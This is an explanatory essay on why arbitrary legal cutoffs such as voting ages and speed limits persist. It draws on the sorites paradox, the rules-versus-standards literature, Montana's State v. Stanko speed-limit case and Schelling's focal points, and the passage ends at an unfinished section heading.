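# Why arbitrary numerical cutoffs such as legal ages and speed limits hold

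## What makes a cutoff arbitrary, and what does it mean for one to hold?

In most countries, people can vote on the day they turn 18 but not the day before. Turning 18 may also change which court hears a criminal charge against them, or whether a contract they sign is binding. Their judgement and character do not change overnight, but legislators still tie many duties and permissions to exact numbers, such as minimum ages for drinking and marrying, speed limits, and limits on the concentration of alcohol in a driver's blood. Some recent laws on artificial intelligence (AI) also set a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

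A *cutoff* is an exact value on a continuous scale at which legal or agreed treatment changes. It is *arbitrary* when there are reasons to choose a value within some range, but none to prefer the exact value to its close neighbours. For example, there are good reasons to set the voting age somewhere between 8 and 40, but nothing about how people mature favours 18 years over 18 years and a week. Yet many arbitrary cutoffs last for generations, which is odd when there is so little reason to prefer them to nearby values.

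### What the sorites argument proves

The complaint against the eighteenth birthday is a version of a very old puzzle. Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, usually gets the credit for it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997). One grain of wheat does not make a heap. Adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. So a million grains do not make a heap either. (*Soros* is Greek for heap.) With ages, the argument runs like this:

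- A person aged 8 is too young to vote.
- Someone who is too young on one day is still too young on the next.
- Therefore a person aged 40 is too young to vote.

The same argument also works in reverse. A person of 40 is old enough, and being one day younger cannot matter, so a child of 8 is old enough too. An argument that leads to both conclusions cannot be a good reason to believe either. The suspect premise is that one day cannot matter. It assumes what philosophers call the *tolerance* of a vague word, meaning that if the word applies to one case, it also applies to any case that differs only slightly.

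Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong with it. Epistemicists hold that "too young" has a sharp boundary on a particular day, but that nobody can find out which day. Supervaluationists hold that no fact settles the cases in the middle of the range, because the term can be made precise in many admissible ways, each with its own boundary. On either view, a legislator has to pick a day without being able to show that it is the right one.

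The argument shows only that no exact point is privileged. Some points are still better than others, since 18 is plainly a better cutoff than 8 or 40. The argument also does not show that a legislature should decline to pick a point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington on the dieter who never cares about the difference that one chocolate will make, and who presumably never loses weight. The economist David Friedman describes his own remedy, which is to weigh himself every morning and eat no ice cream on days when he is above 160 pounds. He grants that 160.1 is no worse than 160 in any way that matters, and that his scale is not that accurate. The number is useful because the part of him that enjoys eating could more easily get around a more complicated rule.

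### Rules, standards and misplaced people

A number like 160 pounds or 18 years is typical of a *rule*, a law whose content the lawmaker fixes before anyone acts. A *standard* is a law whose content a judge or official settles case by case afterwards. In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, the law professor Adam Kolber (2016) contrasts the rule "no faster than 60 miles per hour" with the standard "no driving at an unsafe speed." Under the rule, a driver doing a harmless 65 on an empty road in clear weather breaks the law, while a driver doing 59 on packed ice in heavy traffic does not. Lawyers call the first mistake *over-inclusion* and the second *under-inclusion*.

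Legal ages routinely lead to both mistakes. A minimum voting age of 18 excludes well-informed 17-year-olds and admits heedless 18-year-olds. A law that gave the vote to anyone "mature enough" would avoid both mistakes in theory, but someone would have to assess each applicant's maturity. Kolber, who discusses the problem for ages of consent, thinks this would be extraordinarily impractical and invasive even if officials knew how to do it. Kerr (2020), in *Line-Drawing*, attributes the difficulty to scale, since a law applies for years to perhaps millions of people its makers will never meet. A blunt test will regulate some of them too tightly and others too loosely, while a tailored one requires somebody to establish the facts of every case, which soon gets expensive.

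The U.S. Supreme Court made this trade openly in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), which concerned a defendant who had committed a murder at 17. The court ruled that the Constitution forbids the death penalty for anyone who was under 18 at the time of the crime. Justice Anthony Kennedy conceded in the opinion that the qualities of youth do not disappear when a person turns 18. "However, a line must be drawn," he wrote, as quoted by the Death Penalty Information Center.

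### Three senses of "hold"

People who say that a cutoff holds may mean that the number stays the same, that officials apply it without exceptions, or that people keep to the permitted side of it. These meanings are easy to confuse, but in practice a cutoff can hold in one sense and not in another.

A speed limit can hold in the sense that it stays in law for decades, even while many drivers exceed it every day. Officials may also make exceptions. *Police Discretion and Public Safety* (Gonçalves and Mello, 2023) studies highway patrol officers who depart from statutory fines, some more readily than others. A speeding driver's fine therefore depends partly on which officer stops them, even though the limit itself has not changed.

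The age cutoff in *Roper*, by contrast, has moved but is applied about as strictly as any legal rule. In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to bar the execution of offenders aged 16 and 17, and *Roper* raised the constitutional minimum sixteen years later. Prosecutors may no longer argue that a particular 17-year-old was mature enough to be executed.

The distinction matters because what helps a cutoff hold in one sense may not help it hold in another. Lack of interest in changing a speed limit can keep a legislature from reopening it, but doesn't make drivers slow down. The supports may even work against each other. A limit that the police enforce loosely might last longer because drivers who dislike it have less reason to campaign against it.

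### Why the exact place often matters little

In many cases, choosing a slightly wrong number does very little damage, which helps explain why societies put up with arbitrary ones. The damage is small for a simple mathematical reason.

Take the age for a full driving licence. If the age is very low, more people die in crashes; if it is very high, many careful young adults cannot drive to work. Somewhere in between is a best value, c*, the age at which the benefit of a licence just equals the added danger. Suppose that the legislature misses it and sets the cutoff at c, which is too low by a distance d. The mistake admits a band of people, d wide, who ought to have waited. Those nearest to c* do almost no net harm, because for them benefit and danger nearly balance. The harm per person grows steadily towards the far edge of the band, so the average person in it does half as much harm as the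 youngest. The extra loss to society is the width of the band times the average harm, which comes to

½k(c − c*)²

where k measures how fast the net harm grows with distance from the best age. (In terms of calculus, a smooth curve is flat at its lowest point, so the first term that counts is the squared one.) The same reasoning covers a cutoff that is too high, with careful drivers kept waiting in place of dangerous ones let loose.

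Because the loss depends on the square of the error, small errors cause very little loss. An error of a full year causes a loss of ½k. An error of a tenth of a year, about five weeks, causes a loss of 0.005k, one hundredth as much. An error of one day causes less than a hundred-thousandth of the loss from a full year. No legislature knows c* to within five weeks, and it has little reason to find out. This makes the idea of a range somewhat clearer. The range is the set of values around c* where the extra loss is too small to be worth arguing about.

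It also shows where the sorites premise fails, at least for questions of policy. "One day makes no difference" is very nearly true close to c*, but becomes less true further away. If a cutoff is already three years off, one more day of error does roughly 2,200 times as much harm as the first day did.

The argument has two conditions, and either can fail. One is that the loss changes smoothly as the cutoff moves. If a bridge collapses under 20 tonnes, a posted limit of 21 tonnes is much worse than one of 19. Harm can also jump at a value because someone else has set a cutoff there. If a state sets its drinking age just above its neighbour's, young people may drive across the border to buy alcohol, which they would have no reason to do if the two ages matched. In cases like these there are reasons to prefer one value to the next, so the cutoff is not arbitrary in the sense defined above.

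The other condition is that the chosen number is close to the best one. Because harm grows with the square of the error, a cutoff that is three years off does nine times as much harm as one that is one year off, and the formula is only an approximation that gets worse with distance. The age in *Roper* may be too far from the best one. The Death Penalty Information Center reports newer neuroscience research suggesting that 18 is too low a cutoff for the death penalty. If that is right, the case for a higher age could be strong, but it would not be a case for raising the age by only a month, and its supporters would still have to choose another number that is just as arbitrary.

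### Graduated consequences

Wherever a cutoff is set, people next to it face the whole jump in treatment, and Kolber objects to that jump. He calls a law *smooth* when a gradual change in the facts produces a gradual change in treatment, as with a dimmer switch, and *bumpy* when a gradual change sometimes does nothing and sometimes does a great deal, as with an ordinary light switch. Arkansas can add ten years to the sentence of someone who sells drugs within 1,000 feet of a school, but it adds nothing at 1,001 feet and no more at 100 feet than at 900. Under Montana's age-of-consent law, one day's difference in the younger person's age can mean the difference between no liability and a four-year minimum sentence. Yet the main theories of punishment, whether based on desert or deterrence, call for penalties that rise gradually with the factors relevant under each theory. Kolber describes the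 gap between those penalties and the ones bumpy laws impose as rounding error that people serve in prison.

He has a point that the quadratic argument does not refute. Suppose the right penalty rises evenly from nothing to four years over some range of conduct, but a court can impose only nothing or four years. Wherever the line is, someone near it will get a sentence at least two years too long or too short, and moving the line changes who that is. Four steps of one year each would cut the largest error to six months.

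His remedy is to graduate the consequences, which is a separate matter from choosing between a rule and a standard. A flat $100 fine for any speed above 60 miles per hour is a rule, and so is a fine of $10 for each mile per hour above 60, but the penalty under the second rises gradually instead of jumping. Both cost a driver $100 at 70, but at 61 the second costs only $10, so neither the driver nor the officer has much reason to argue about where the line is. *Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber 2021) adds that graduation makes mistakes about the line less serious, because when consequences rise gradually, a slightly misplaced line produces treatment that is only slightly wrong.

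In *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, Katz and Sandroni (2021) reply to Kolber that much law is still bumpy because in-between cases often cannot be ranked. They borrow an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, in which a thousand people scattered across Hyde Park and six angry people outside a government building may both be borderline crowds, but we cannot say which is more of a crowd. A court cannot give a case sixty per cent of the treatment if the case has no place on a scale. This objection fails against graduating by age or speed, because ages and speeds can be ranked. It has more force against graduating by maturity, so it is, if anything, a reason for lawmakers to use age instead.

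The practical drawbacks of smoothing are harder to dismiss, and Kolber concedes most of them. It is usually easier to decide whether someone crossed a line than how far along the scale they were. Wide sentencing ranges give people less warning of what they face and leave more room for a judge's biases. Some jumps can't be smoothed at all, because the step from no nights in prison to one is far bigger than the step from 999 to 1,000. Kolber claims only that criminal law is bumpier than these drawbacks justify. That seems right for the school zones, but it still allows for many cutoffs.

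Graduated consequences work best where officials already measure the relevant quantity and can adjust the consequence in small steps. Speeding fines meet both conditions, since the radar gun that shows a driver was over the limit also shows by how much. Accident compensation is also easy to divide, although a court has to estimate each party's share of the blame. Many American jurisdictions used to deny all compensation to an injured person who was even slightly at fault, and Kolber reports that most have switched to reducing the award in proportion to that person's fault. Some of these still have a cutoff at one half, awarding nothing unless the defendant bears more than half of the responsibility.

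Graduated driving licences replace one large jump in what a driver may do with several smaller ones. A learner drives under supervision, then alone but with limits on night driving or passengers, and finally without restriction. Each stage still begins at an exact age or after an exact number of months, so the scheme contains more arbitrary numbers than a single licensing age does, but less depends on each. Voting has no such intermediate stages. A legislature could in principle give a 17-year-old nine-tenths of a vote, but as long as every ballot counts either once or not at all, it can choose only the age at which people gain the vote.

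## What does a number provide that the word "reasonable" does not?

A legislature that dislikes arbitrary numbers can make the consequences increase gradually, or it can leave the number out. In December 1995, Montana stopped setting a numerical speed limit for ordinary daytime driving but kept numerical limits for heavy trucks and night driving. For three years, ordinary drivers on the same roads were therefore subject to a numerical rule at night but only a general standard during the day.

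### Montana without a number

The Montana legislature passed a speed law with no number in it in 1955. Congress displaced that law in 1974 when, to save fuel during the oil crisis, it made federal highway money depend on a maximum speed of 55 miles per hour (mph) in every state. In 1987 it let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstates, and in 1995 it repealed the national limit. Montana had never repealed its 1955 law, so that law came back into force. Today's Trucking's *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits* reports that Montana was then the only state without a numerical daytime speed limit for cars and light trucks. At night its limits were still 65 mph on interstates and 55 mph on two-lane highways.

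People called the daytime standard "reasonable and prudent." The statute required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" given the traffic, their brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the grade and width of the road, its surface and the view ahead. This is hard to fault as a description of good driving, and much better than "no faster than 65."

Drivers told only to keep to a "reasonable" speed don't know how fast everyone else will be going. Vehicles moving at very different speeds have to keep overtaking each other. A posted number can help drivers predict each other's speed, including drivers who don't fear a fine.

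Drivers who already share an idea of a sensible speed may have less need of a sign. The law professor Korobkin (2000) points out in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* that a standard tied to community norms can be easier to follow than a rule. He gives the example of a manufacturer who wants to dump a by-product in a landfill near people's homes. If the law allows disposal where it is reasonable, the manufacturer will probably have to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the cost of the alternatives. If the law requires only what similar firms do, complying is probably easier than learning a complicated rule. Montana's statute was closer to the first kind of standard, because it required drivers to weigh a list of conditions that did not include how other people drove. Residents may have followed local habit anyway, but visitors, who had no such habit to go by, could have quickly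 read a number off a sign.

### *State v. Stanko*

The experiment ended because of a ticket that a highway patrol officer gave Rudy Stanko on a two-lane road in eastern Montana in March 1996. Stanko, driving a new Camaro, overtook the officer at about eight on a Sunday morning, and the officer followed him for about eight miles at a steady 85 mph before ticketing him. It was daylight, the road was dry, and there was almost no traffic, but the road was narrow, with hills, curves, no shoulders and occasional frost heaves (bumps that freezing ground pushes up). Stanko, who was fifty, said he drove about 50,000 miles a year and had never had an accident. The officer testified that 85 mph was unreasonable there but offered no opinion about what speed would have been reasonable.

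Two juries in turn convicted Stanko. He appealed, and the Montana Supreme Court reversed the conviction by four votes to three in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998). The majority relied on the *void-for-vagueness* doctrine. Under this doctrine, a criminal law violates the constitutional guarantee of due process if it is too unclear either to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids or to give the police and the courts even minimal guidelines for enforcing it. The U.S. Supreme Court, whose decisions the Montana justices quoted, has called the second defect the more important.

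The evidence on fair notice came mostly from the state's lawyer, Attorney General Joseph Mazurek. At the hearing, the justices asked him what speed would have been reasonable where Stanko got his ticket, and he could not give a number. They then assumed the easiest conditions, a new car with good brakes on a dry interstate, on a clear day in light traffic, and asked at what speed a driver could be sure of obeying the law. Mazurek answered that it depended on the place, the officer's discretion and the driver's judgement. When a justice concluded that a driver just wouldn't know, Mazurek agreed, saying "You don't know," but added that the statute contained a lot of good guidance.

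A driver who does 64 mph can be sure of not breaking a 65 mph limit. Under Montana's standard, no practical speed offered that assurance. Cautious drivers could slow down, but neither they nor the state's chief law enforcement officer could say how much slower was enough.

The second defect, the majority concluded, was that the legislature had left a basic policy question to police officers, judges and juries, who had to decide case by case how fast was too fast. Montana had about 190 patrol officers on the road, and Mazurek confirmed that they had no specific guidelines on when a speed became illegal. The statute's list of relevant conditions did not fix this, because it assigned them no weights. An officer who cared most about the empty road and another who cared most about the hills could reach opposite conclusions about the same car, and both would be applying the law correctly.

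The majority also thought the law required calculations that were too much to expect of people. To find a reasonable speed on that road, someone would have to compare how far the driver could see with how far the car needed to stop, as highway engineers normally do before they put up a sign. Stanko, the officer and two juries had all judged his speed without making that comparison, and even in his case the result is not obvious. Assuming a reaction time of a second and a half and hard braking on a dry surface, a car at 85 mph needs about 530 feet to stop. The officer stayed between 249 and 374 feet behind the Camaro and never lost sight of it, so the view was at least that long, but that does not show it ever reached 530 feet.

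All three dissenters thought the law clear enough. Justice Jim Regnier, joined by Justice Karla Gray, argued that Stanko could not complain of vagueness because his own conduct plainly fell under the statute. The road had steep hills, sharp curves and access tracks that ranchers used to bring hay to their cattle, and according to the officer, Stanko could not have stopped for an obstruction beyond the crest of a hill. The argument has some force because, as with the heap, uncertainty about cases in the middle does not make every case uncertain. Anyone would call 150 mph on sheet ice unreasonable. But seven justices with the whole record in front of them split four to three on whether 85 mph was one of the clear cases, which is evidence that drivers could not easily have known either.

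Chief Justice J. A. Turnage added that the law had been in place for forty-three years and that other citizens had apparently understood it. The national speed limit had displaced the law for about half of that time, but Montanans did live under the standard from 1955 until 1974, and many may well have felt that they understood it. They probably knew only how people around them drove, which would not necessarily have let them predict what an officer or a jury would decide.

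The majority objected only to punishing people for speed alone without having told them what speed was too fast. It left the offences of reckless and careless driving in place, although "careless," like "reasonable," specifies no number. A prosecutor under those laws needs evidence of something besides speed, such as a driver losing control or endangering other people. A week later, the Montana Supreme Court (1998) applied the decision to a driver named Leuchtman and held that he could not be convicted for his speed alone.

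Montana now had no enforceable daytime speed limit for cars. Mazurek, who had defended the lack of a number at the hearing, asked the legislature to set numerical limits as soon as possible. He proposed 75 mph on interstates and, on two-lane roads, 70 mph by day and 65 mph at night. The legislature amended the speed law in 1999, and the law now has numerical limits again. Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (2023) lists 80 mph on interstates outside the larger urban areas and, on most other highways, the 70 mph by day and 65 mph at night that Mazurek proposed.

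Montana's old standard still applies alongside the numerical limits. Drivers must slow down to whatever speed is "reasonable and prudent" in the conditions, so keeping to 70 mph is no defence in a blizzard. The standard would also cover the driver in Kolber's example who does 59 on packed ice under a limit of 60. Drivers know the maximum speed in advance, and the standard still prohibits dangerous driving below it. The standard brings back some uncertainty, but only where the weather, the traffic or the road has already given the driver a reason to slow down.

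### Paying before or paying afterwards

By not choosing a speed in 1955, Montana's lawmakers left that work to the officers, judges and drivers of the 1990s. The legal economist Kaplow (1992) analyzed this kind of shift more generally in *Rules Versus Standards*. Somebody has to work out what the law requires under either a rule or a standard. The lawmaker can do it once at the start, or other people can do it again for every case.

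According to Korobkin, a rule takes more work to write and a standard takes more work to apply. Officials setting a speed limit have to consider weather, light and bends in the road in advance, but a court applying the limit needs only the driver's speed. A standard is quick to draft, but each court must collect more facts and then decide what follows from them.

The comparison is easy to put into symbols. Let R be the extra cost of drafting the rule, r the cost of deciding one case under it, s the cost of deciding one case under the standard, and n the number of cases over the life of the law. The rule costs R + nr in total and the standard costs ns. The rule is cheaper when

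R + nr < ns

and therefore, as long as s is larger than r, when

n > R / (s − r)

Suppose, using invented figures, that surveys, hearings and drafting for a speed limit cost $400,000. Each case under the limit then costs $50 to decide, because only the speed matters. Under a "reasonable speed" standard, each case costs $450, because the court has to hear about brakes and hills. The limit saves $400 per case, so it breaks even at 1,000 cases, when either law has cost $450,000. With 100 cases, the limit costs $405,000 and the standard $45,000. With 6,000 cases, the limit costs $700,000 and the standard $2.7 million.

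Korobkin concludes that rules are cheaper than standards when identical disputes arise often, because under a standard courts must repeatedly work out the legal consequences of the same facts. Traffic law produces large numbers of nearly identical cases, so drafting a precise rule is worth the extra work.

A number saves more than court time, because people have to interpret a law before they act as well as after someone accuses them of breaking it. Kaplow's analysis includes this earlier effort, which could be large for speed limits because a great many drivers have to choose a speed for each one who ends up in court. Suppose there are 1,000 journeys for each court case, and that working out a reasonable speed takes each driver ten cents' worth of effort more than reading a sign. This adds $100 to the saving per case and lowers the break-even point from 1,000 cases to 800. A Montana resident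 who drove by habit might have made no extra effort, but someone crossing the state for the first time would have had to work out a reasonable speed or guess.

A standard can lead to more hearings as well as longer ones. Korobkin uses a simple economic model of litigation, in which two sides go to court only when they disagree about what the court will do. If both expect the same result, they can settle on it and save the cost of a hearing. A driver whom radar recorded at 80 mph has little hope of winning if the limit is 65, but if the law only requires a reasonable speed, the driver can hope for a judge or jury that thinks 80 was fine.

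### When a standard is cheaper

The same formula shows when a rule is not worth writing. If a problem reaches court only twenty times a year, the invented rule above would take fifty years to recover its drafting cost. Korobkin concludes that standards suit rare conduct, because a rule's drafting cost would be spread over few cases and the rule would save little repeated work.

Standards also suit conduct that varies a great deal. A speed limit can ignore most differences between drivers and still work tolerably well, but in other areas of law a dozen facts may matter, in combinations that nobody can list beforehand. One of Korobkin's examples is child custody after a divorce. A rule that always gave custody to the mother would be easy to apply but often wrong. Deciding what is in the child's best interests is harder, but it allows a court to consider a mother's addiction, or circumstances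 that lawmakers did not foresee.

Mistakes like these need a place in the sum. Let e be the average harm per case from the rule's mistakes, over and above the harm from the mistakes that courts would make under the standard. Each case under the rule then saves s − r − e, and the break-even point becomes

n > R / (s − r − e)

In the invented example, the rule saved $400 a case. If its extra mistakes do $300 of harm per case, the saving shrinks to $100 and the rule needs 4,000 cases to break even instead of 1,000. If they do more than $400 of harm, the rule loses money on every case, so more cases increase the loss. High volume alone therefore doesn't justify a number, just as the large number of custody disputes wouldn't make "the mother always wins" a good law.

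This harm, e, is different from the small loss that comes from putting a cutoff in slightly the wrong place. It comes from differences between cases that have the same number, such as two drivers at 70 mph, one on an empty road and one in fog, so moving the limit cannot remove it. Lawmakers can reduce it by making the rule more detailed. Kaplow insists that how detailed a law is and when it gets its content are separate questions. Montana's present speed law is a fairly detailed rule. It sets different limits for day and night, defines daytime as running from half an hour before sunrise to half an hour after sunset, and lets drivers on two-lane roads exceed the limit by 10 mph to overtake in a marked passing zone. Each refinement removes some mistakes, raises R, and usually introduces another arbitrary number.

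Change over time is another reason to prefer a standard. Korobkin gives the example of a safety device that costs more than it is worth this year but will be cheap enough next year. A rule that excuses manufacturers from installing it will soon be wrong, and lawmakers will have to pay to write another. A duty to install whatever safety devices are worth their cost can stay as it is. A rule saves money only if it reaches its break-even point before it goes out of date, and a rule about a quickly changing product may never reach it. With 5,000 cases a year, the invented speed limit would pay for itself in under eleven weeks, and it would keep saving money for years if the best speed for the road changes only slowly.

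Lawmakers do not always have to make a law precise at the start. Korobkin describes rules and standards as two ends of a spectrum, and a law can move along it. Suppose a statute requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments, and a court decides that an apartment without heating is not habitable. If later courts treat that decision as binding, landlords have a definite rule about heating that no legislature had to draft. Montana's speed standard never developed this way. A jury that convicts or acquits a driver at 85 mph decides only that case, so the next driver still has no number to rely on.

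A rule can also turn into a standard. Korobkin imagines a 65 mph limit that judges sometimes waive, say for a driver taking a sick friend to hospital. The limit is still a rule if such exceptions are few. If judges excuse fast drivers often and unpredictably, it has in effect become a standard, and it costs more than either a true rule or an ordinary standard, because the public has paid R to draft it and still pays close to s for every case. The saving in Kaplow's analysis depends on officials mostly refusing to consider even good reasons for an exception.

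## How does one number become the one everybody expects?

When Montana stopped setting a daytime speed limit, drivers lost a shared guide to how fast others would drive. Several different limits would have worked about equally well as a guide, so a number's merits can't fully explain why everyone expects it rather than a nearby one.

### Two drivers and three speeds

Suppose two drivers, A and B, share a stretch of road, and each has to choose a speed without knowing the other's choice. If they choose the same speed, the trip is smooth and each gets a payoff of 10. If they choose different speeds, one of them has to keep braking or overtaking, and each gets 4. For simplicity, every mismatch is equally bad. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

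| | B drives at 55 | B drives at 65 | B drives at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A drives at 55** | 10, 10 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| **A drives at 65** | 4, 4 | 10, 10 | 4, 4 |
| **A drives at 75** | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 10, 10 |

Game theorists call a pair of choices an *equilibrium* when neither person could do better by changing alone. Both drivers doing 65 is an equilibrium, because a driver who switched to 55 or 75 alone would drop from 10 to 4. Both doing 55 and both doing 75 are equilibria for the same reason. A *coordination game* is a situation like this one, in which people do best by matching and can match in more than one way.

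The payoff is the same whichever speed the drivers match on. Drivers who choose at random will match one time in three and get 6 on average. Studying the table doesn't help, because A's best speed depends on what A expects B to do, which depends on what B expects A to do, and so on. But if each driver expects the other to choose 65, for whatever reason, each does best by driving at 65, and both expectations turn out to be correct.

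The drivers may also disagree about which match is best. Suppose A is in a hurry and gets 12 if both do 75 but only 8 if both do 55, while B dislikes speed and has the opposite payoffs. All three matching pairs are still equilibria, because even 8 is better than 4. This is a *mixed-motive* game, in which people prefer different matches but would each rather accept another's choice than fail to match.

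### How people match without talking

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explains how people solve such problems. He gives the example of a man who loses his wife in a department store when they have not agreed on where to meet. Guessing where she would like to go won't help him, because she will go wherever she expects him to go. Each of them has to think of a place so obvious that the other will be sure it is obvious to both. Such an option is called a *focal point*, or Schelling point.

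Schelling tried a series of puzzles on what he called an unscientific sample of respondents. To succeed at each puzzle, people had to give the same answer as a partner they could not communicate with.

| Task | Most common answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Call heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | Upper left corner | 24 of 41 |
| Name an amount of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |
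| Divide $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
| Choose a meeting place on a map | The bridge | 7 of 8 |

Schelling asked 41 people to tick one of sixteen squares, trying to match one another, and 24 chose the same corner. Two of them would therefore match there about one time in three, compared with one time in sixteen if they had ticked squares at random. He also asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York City if they knew only the date. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. When he asked for any positive number, two-fifths wrote down 1.

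The trials were informal, and Schelling noted that Grand Central may have been popular because his respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut. The trials also don't show whether people were reasoning about each other or just writing down the first thing that came to mind. People who call heads out of habit would match each other without thinking about what anyone else would choose.

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, separated these explanations by comparing people who picked an answer freely with people who were trying to match a partner. If the popular answers came only from habit, the two groups should have answered alike. According to McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, the comparison showed that people with a reason to match think about what others will find salient. An option has *primary salience* if it comes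 to a person's own mind first, and *secondary salience* if the person expects it to come to other people's minds. Someone picking a number freely might choose a birthday or a lucky number, but someone who wants to match a stranger has to ignore both.

The same applies to a driver choosing a speed on a busy road. The driver may think 68 mph is ideal for that stretch, and may be right, but no one else has any reason to expect 68.

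### Round numbers, precedent and announcements

An option works as a focal point if it is conspicuous and unique. Schelling gave some people a map that showed one house and many crossroads. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one and met nobody.

Values on a scale of speed or age are more like the crossroads, because there are many of them and most look like their neighbours. Round numbers stand out because they are few and everyone knows which they are. In the trial with amounts of money, all but three of the 41 answers were powers of ten. Schelling saw the same attraction in real bargaining. He joked that a car salesman who works out his lowest price as $2,507.63 is pleading for someone to relieve him of the $7.63. When governments negotiated their contributions to UNRRA, the relief agency that the Allies set up during the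 Second World War, they considered many formulas and settled on one per cent of gross national product. The United States had wanted that formula anyway, so roundness was not its only advantage.

Whether a number looks round depends on the units people use. A limit of 70 mph is about 112.7 kilometres per hour, which a country using kilometres would be unlikely to choose. Focal points also depend on what people have just been looking at. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a $25 tax bill without talking, and most respondents divided it in proportion to income, $10 to $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, the incomes no longer stood out, and most respondents split the bill equally instead.

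Precedent explains why so many laws use the age of 18 better than roundness does, since 20 is rounder. A legislature choosing a minimum age for some new activity can expect people to think of 18 because other laws already use it. Schelling thought that precedent influenced bargaining far more than logic justified. He pointed to oil-royalty agreements in the Middle East, several of which quickly converged on a 50–50 split in the years after the Second World War.

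A third way to make an option stand out is for someone to announce it. The couple in the department store can find each other if they both see a sign telling separated shoppers to meet at the information booth. The booth need not be the best place to meet, and the management cannot punish people who go elsewhere. Schelling tested something similar with a dispute over a reward. One player had lost $16 and another had found it. The loser had offered a $2 reward, and the finder had demanded half. Each had to write down a claim, and both would get nothing if the claims added up to more than $16. A mediator then suggested to each of them that the loser keep $11 and the finder take $5. All eight losers and all seven finders in the sample followed the suggestion.

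An announcement matters most for numbers that have nothing else to distinguish them. Schelling argued that when wartime enemies cannot negotiate openly, the limits they observe have to differ in kind from the alternatives and "cannot simply be a matter of degree." Neither side used poison gas in the Second World War, and he thought "no gas" was a much easier limit to settle on than "some gas," which would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. A cutoff on a continuous scale is a matter of degree, but a legislature can publish its number and put it on signs, which would let drivers coordinate even on 63 mph. Governments without a common legislature have a harder time, and Schelling's own example of a numerical line between opponents is the 38th parallel in Korea, which was already on the map.

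### Law as an announcement

The usual explanations for why people obey the law are fear of punishment and a belief that the law is legitimate. In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000), McAdams added that a law can change behaviour simply by announcing one way to coordinate. In a new society with no driving customs, people would probably follow a law telling them to drive on the right, even without police and even if they despised the government, because they would not want to crash.

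The theory also applies to disputes in which both sides regard the same outcome as the worst. Schelling imagined a bystander who steps into an intersection to direct traffic after the lights fail. Each driver would like to go first, but a driver who sees the bystander wave the other car through has good reason to stop, even though the bystander has no authority and can't fine anyone. A legislature does something similar when it gives one of two drivers the right of way.

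This is difficult to test on real roads because people may also obey a law out of respect for it or to avoid a penalty. McAdams and Nadler therefore began with a laboratory game that did not mention law. Two players each chose between an aggressive option and a yielding one. If one was aggressive and the other yielded, the aggressive player won $2 and the other got nothing. If both yielded, each won $1, and if both were aggressive, each lost $1. Each player wanted to be aggressive, but only if the other would yield.

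Students played about nine rounds, each against a different partner. In some sessions, before each round, everyone watched a spinner point at random to one of the two outcomes in which one player was aggressive and the other yielded. In other sessions, a fellow student wrote the recommendation on a blackboard. This student was a leader who had either been drawn at random or scored well on a quiz about a recent election. The players knew they could ignore the recommendation.

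| Source of the message | Share of choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| No message | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Leader drawn at random | 74% |
| Leader with a high quiz score | 76% |

The first row is the share of choices that matched what a message would have recommended. Even the spinner made a clear difference, although everyone could see that it had no wisdom or authority. The messages also affected what players thought was fair. They considered aggression fair only when the message had recommended it.

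The effect on whole pairs was smaller. If each player independently follows the message 76 per cent of the time, about 64 per cent of pairs will end up with one aggressive and one yielding player, compared with about 50 per cent without a message.

McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, then tested actual legal rules. They asked 361 people to imagine that a thief had stolen their cat, that Morgan had later bought it in good faith at a market, and that the two of them now disputed who should keep it. Each side had to choose at the same time whether to insist on keeping the cat or give in. Some participants learned that the law favoured Morgan but that the police and courts would not enforce it.

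In one version of the story, if both sides insisted, the person looking after the cat would send it to a distant shelter, where it might be destroyed. Participants in this version had good reason to give in if they expected Morgan to insist. In the other version, the cat would go instead to a responsible new owner far away, and the payoffs made insisting the better choice whatever Morgan did. This version has the structure of a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The players have nothing to coordinate in such a game, so the focal point theory predicts that mentioning the law will have more effect in the first version.

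That is roughly what happened. In the version with the shelter, the share of people who insisted fell from 44 to 27 per cent when they knew the law favoured Morgan. In the prisoner's dilemma, it fell only from 66 to 64 per cent. But the difference between the two effects, which is the crucial comparison, was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

A second experiment gave the theory better support. McAdams and Nadler asked 92 law students to imagine negotiating the compensation for breach of contract, and told some of them that a default rule favoured the other side's proposal. Among students who would have taken either kind of contract over none, hearing this cut the share who insisted on their own proposal from 72 to 42 per cent. Among those who preferred no contract to one on the other side's terms, the share fell only from 90 to 78 per cent. The difference between the effects was significant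 this time, though the sample was small for four conditions and no money was at stake.

According to McAdams and Nadler, a law can work this way only if people know about it, it is clear enough for them to interpret it the same way, and no stronger focal point competes with it. Montana's "reasonable and prudent" standard was not clear enough. A posted limit of 65 is clear, but if drivers on a particular road have long been doing 75, that habit may be the stronger focal point.

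### When people prefer different numbers

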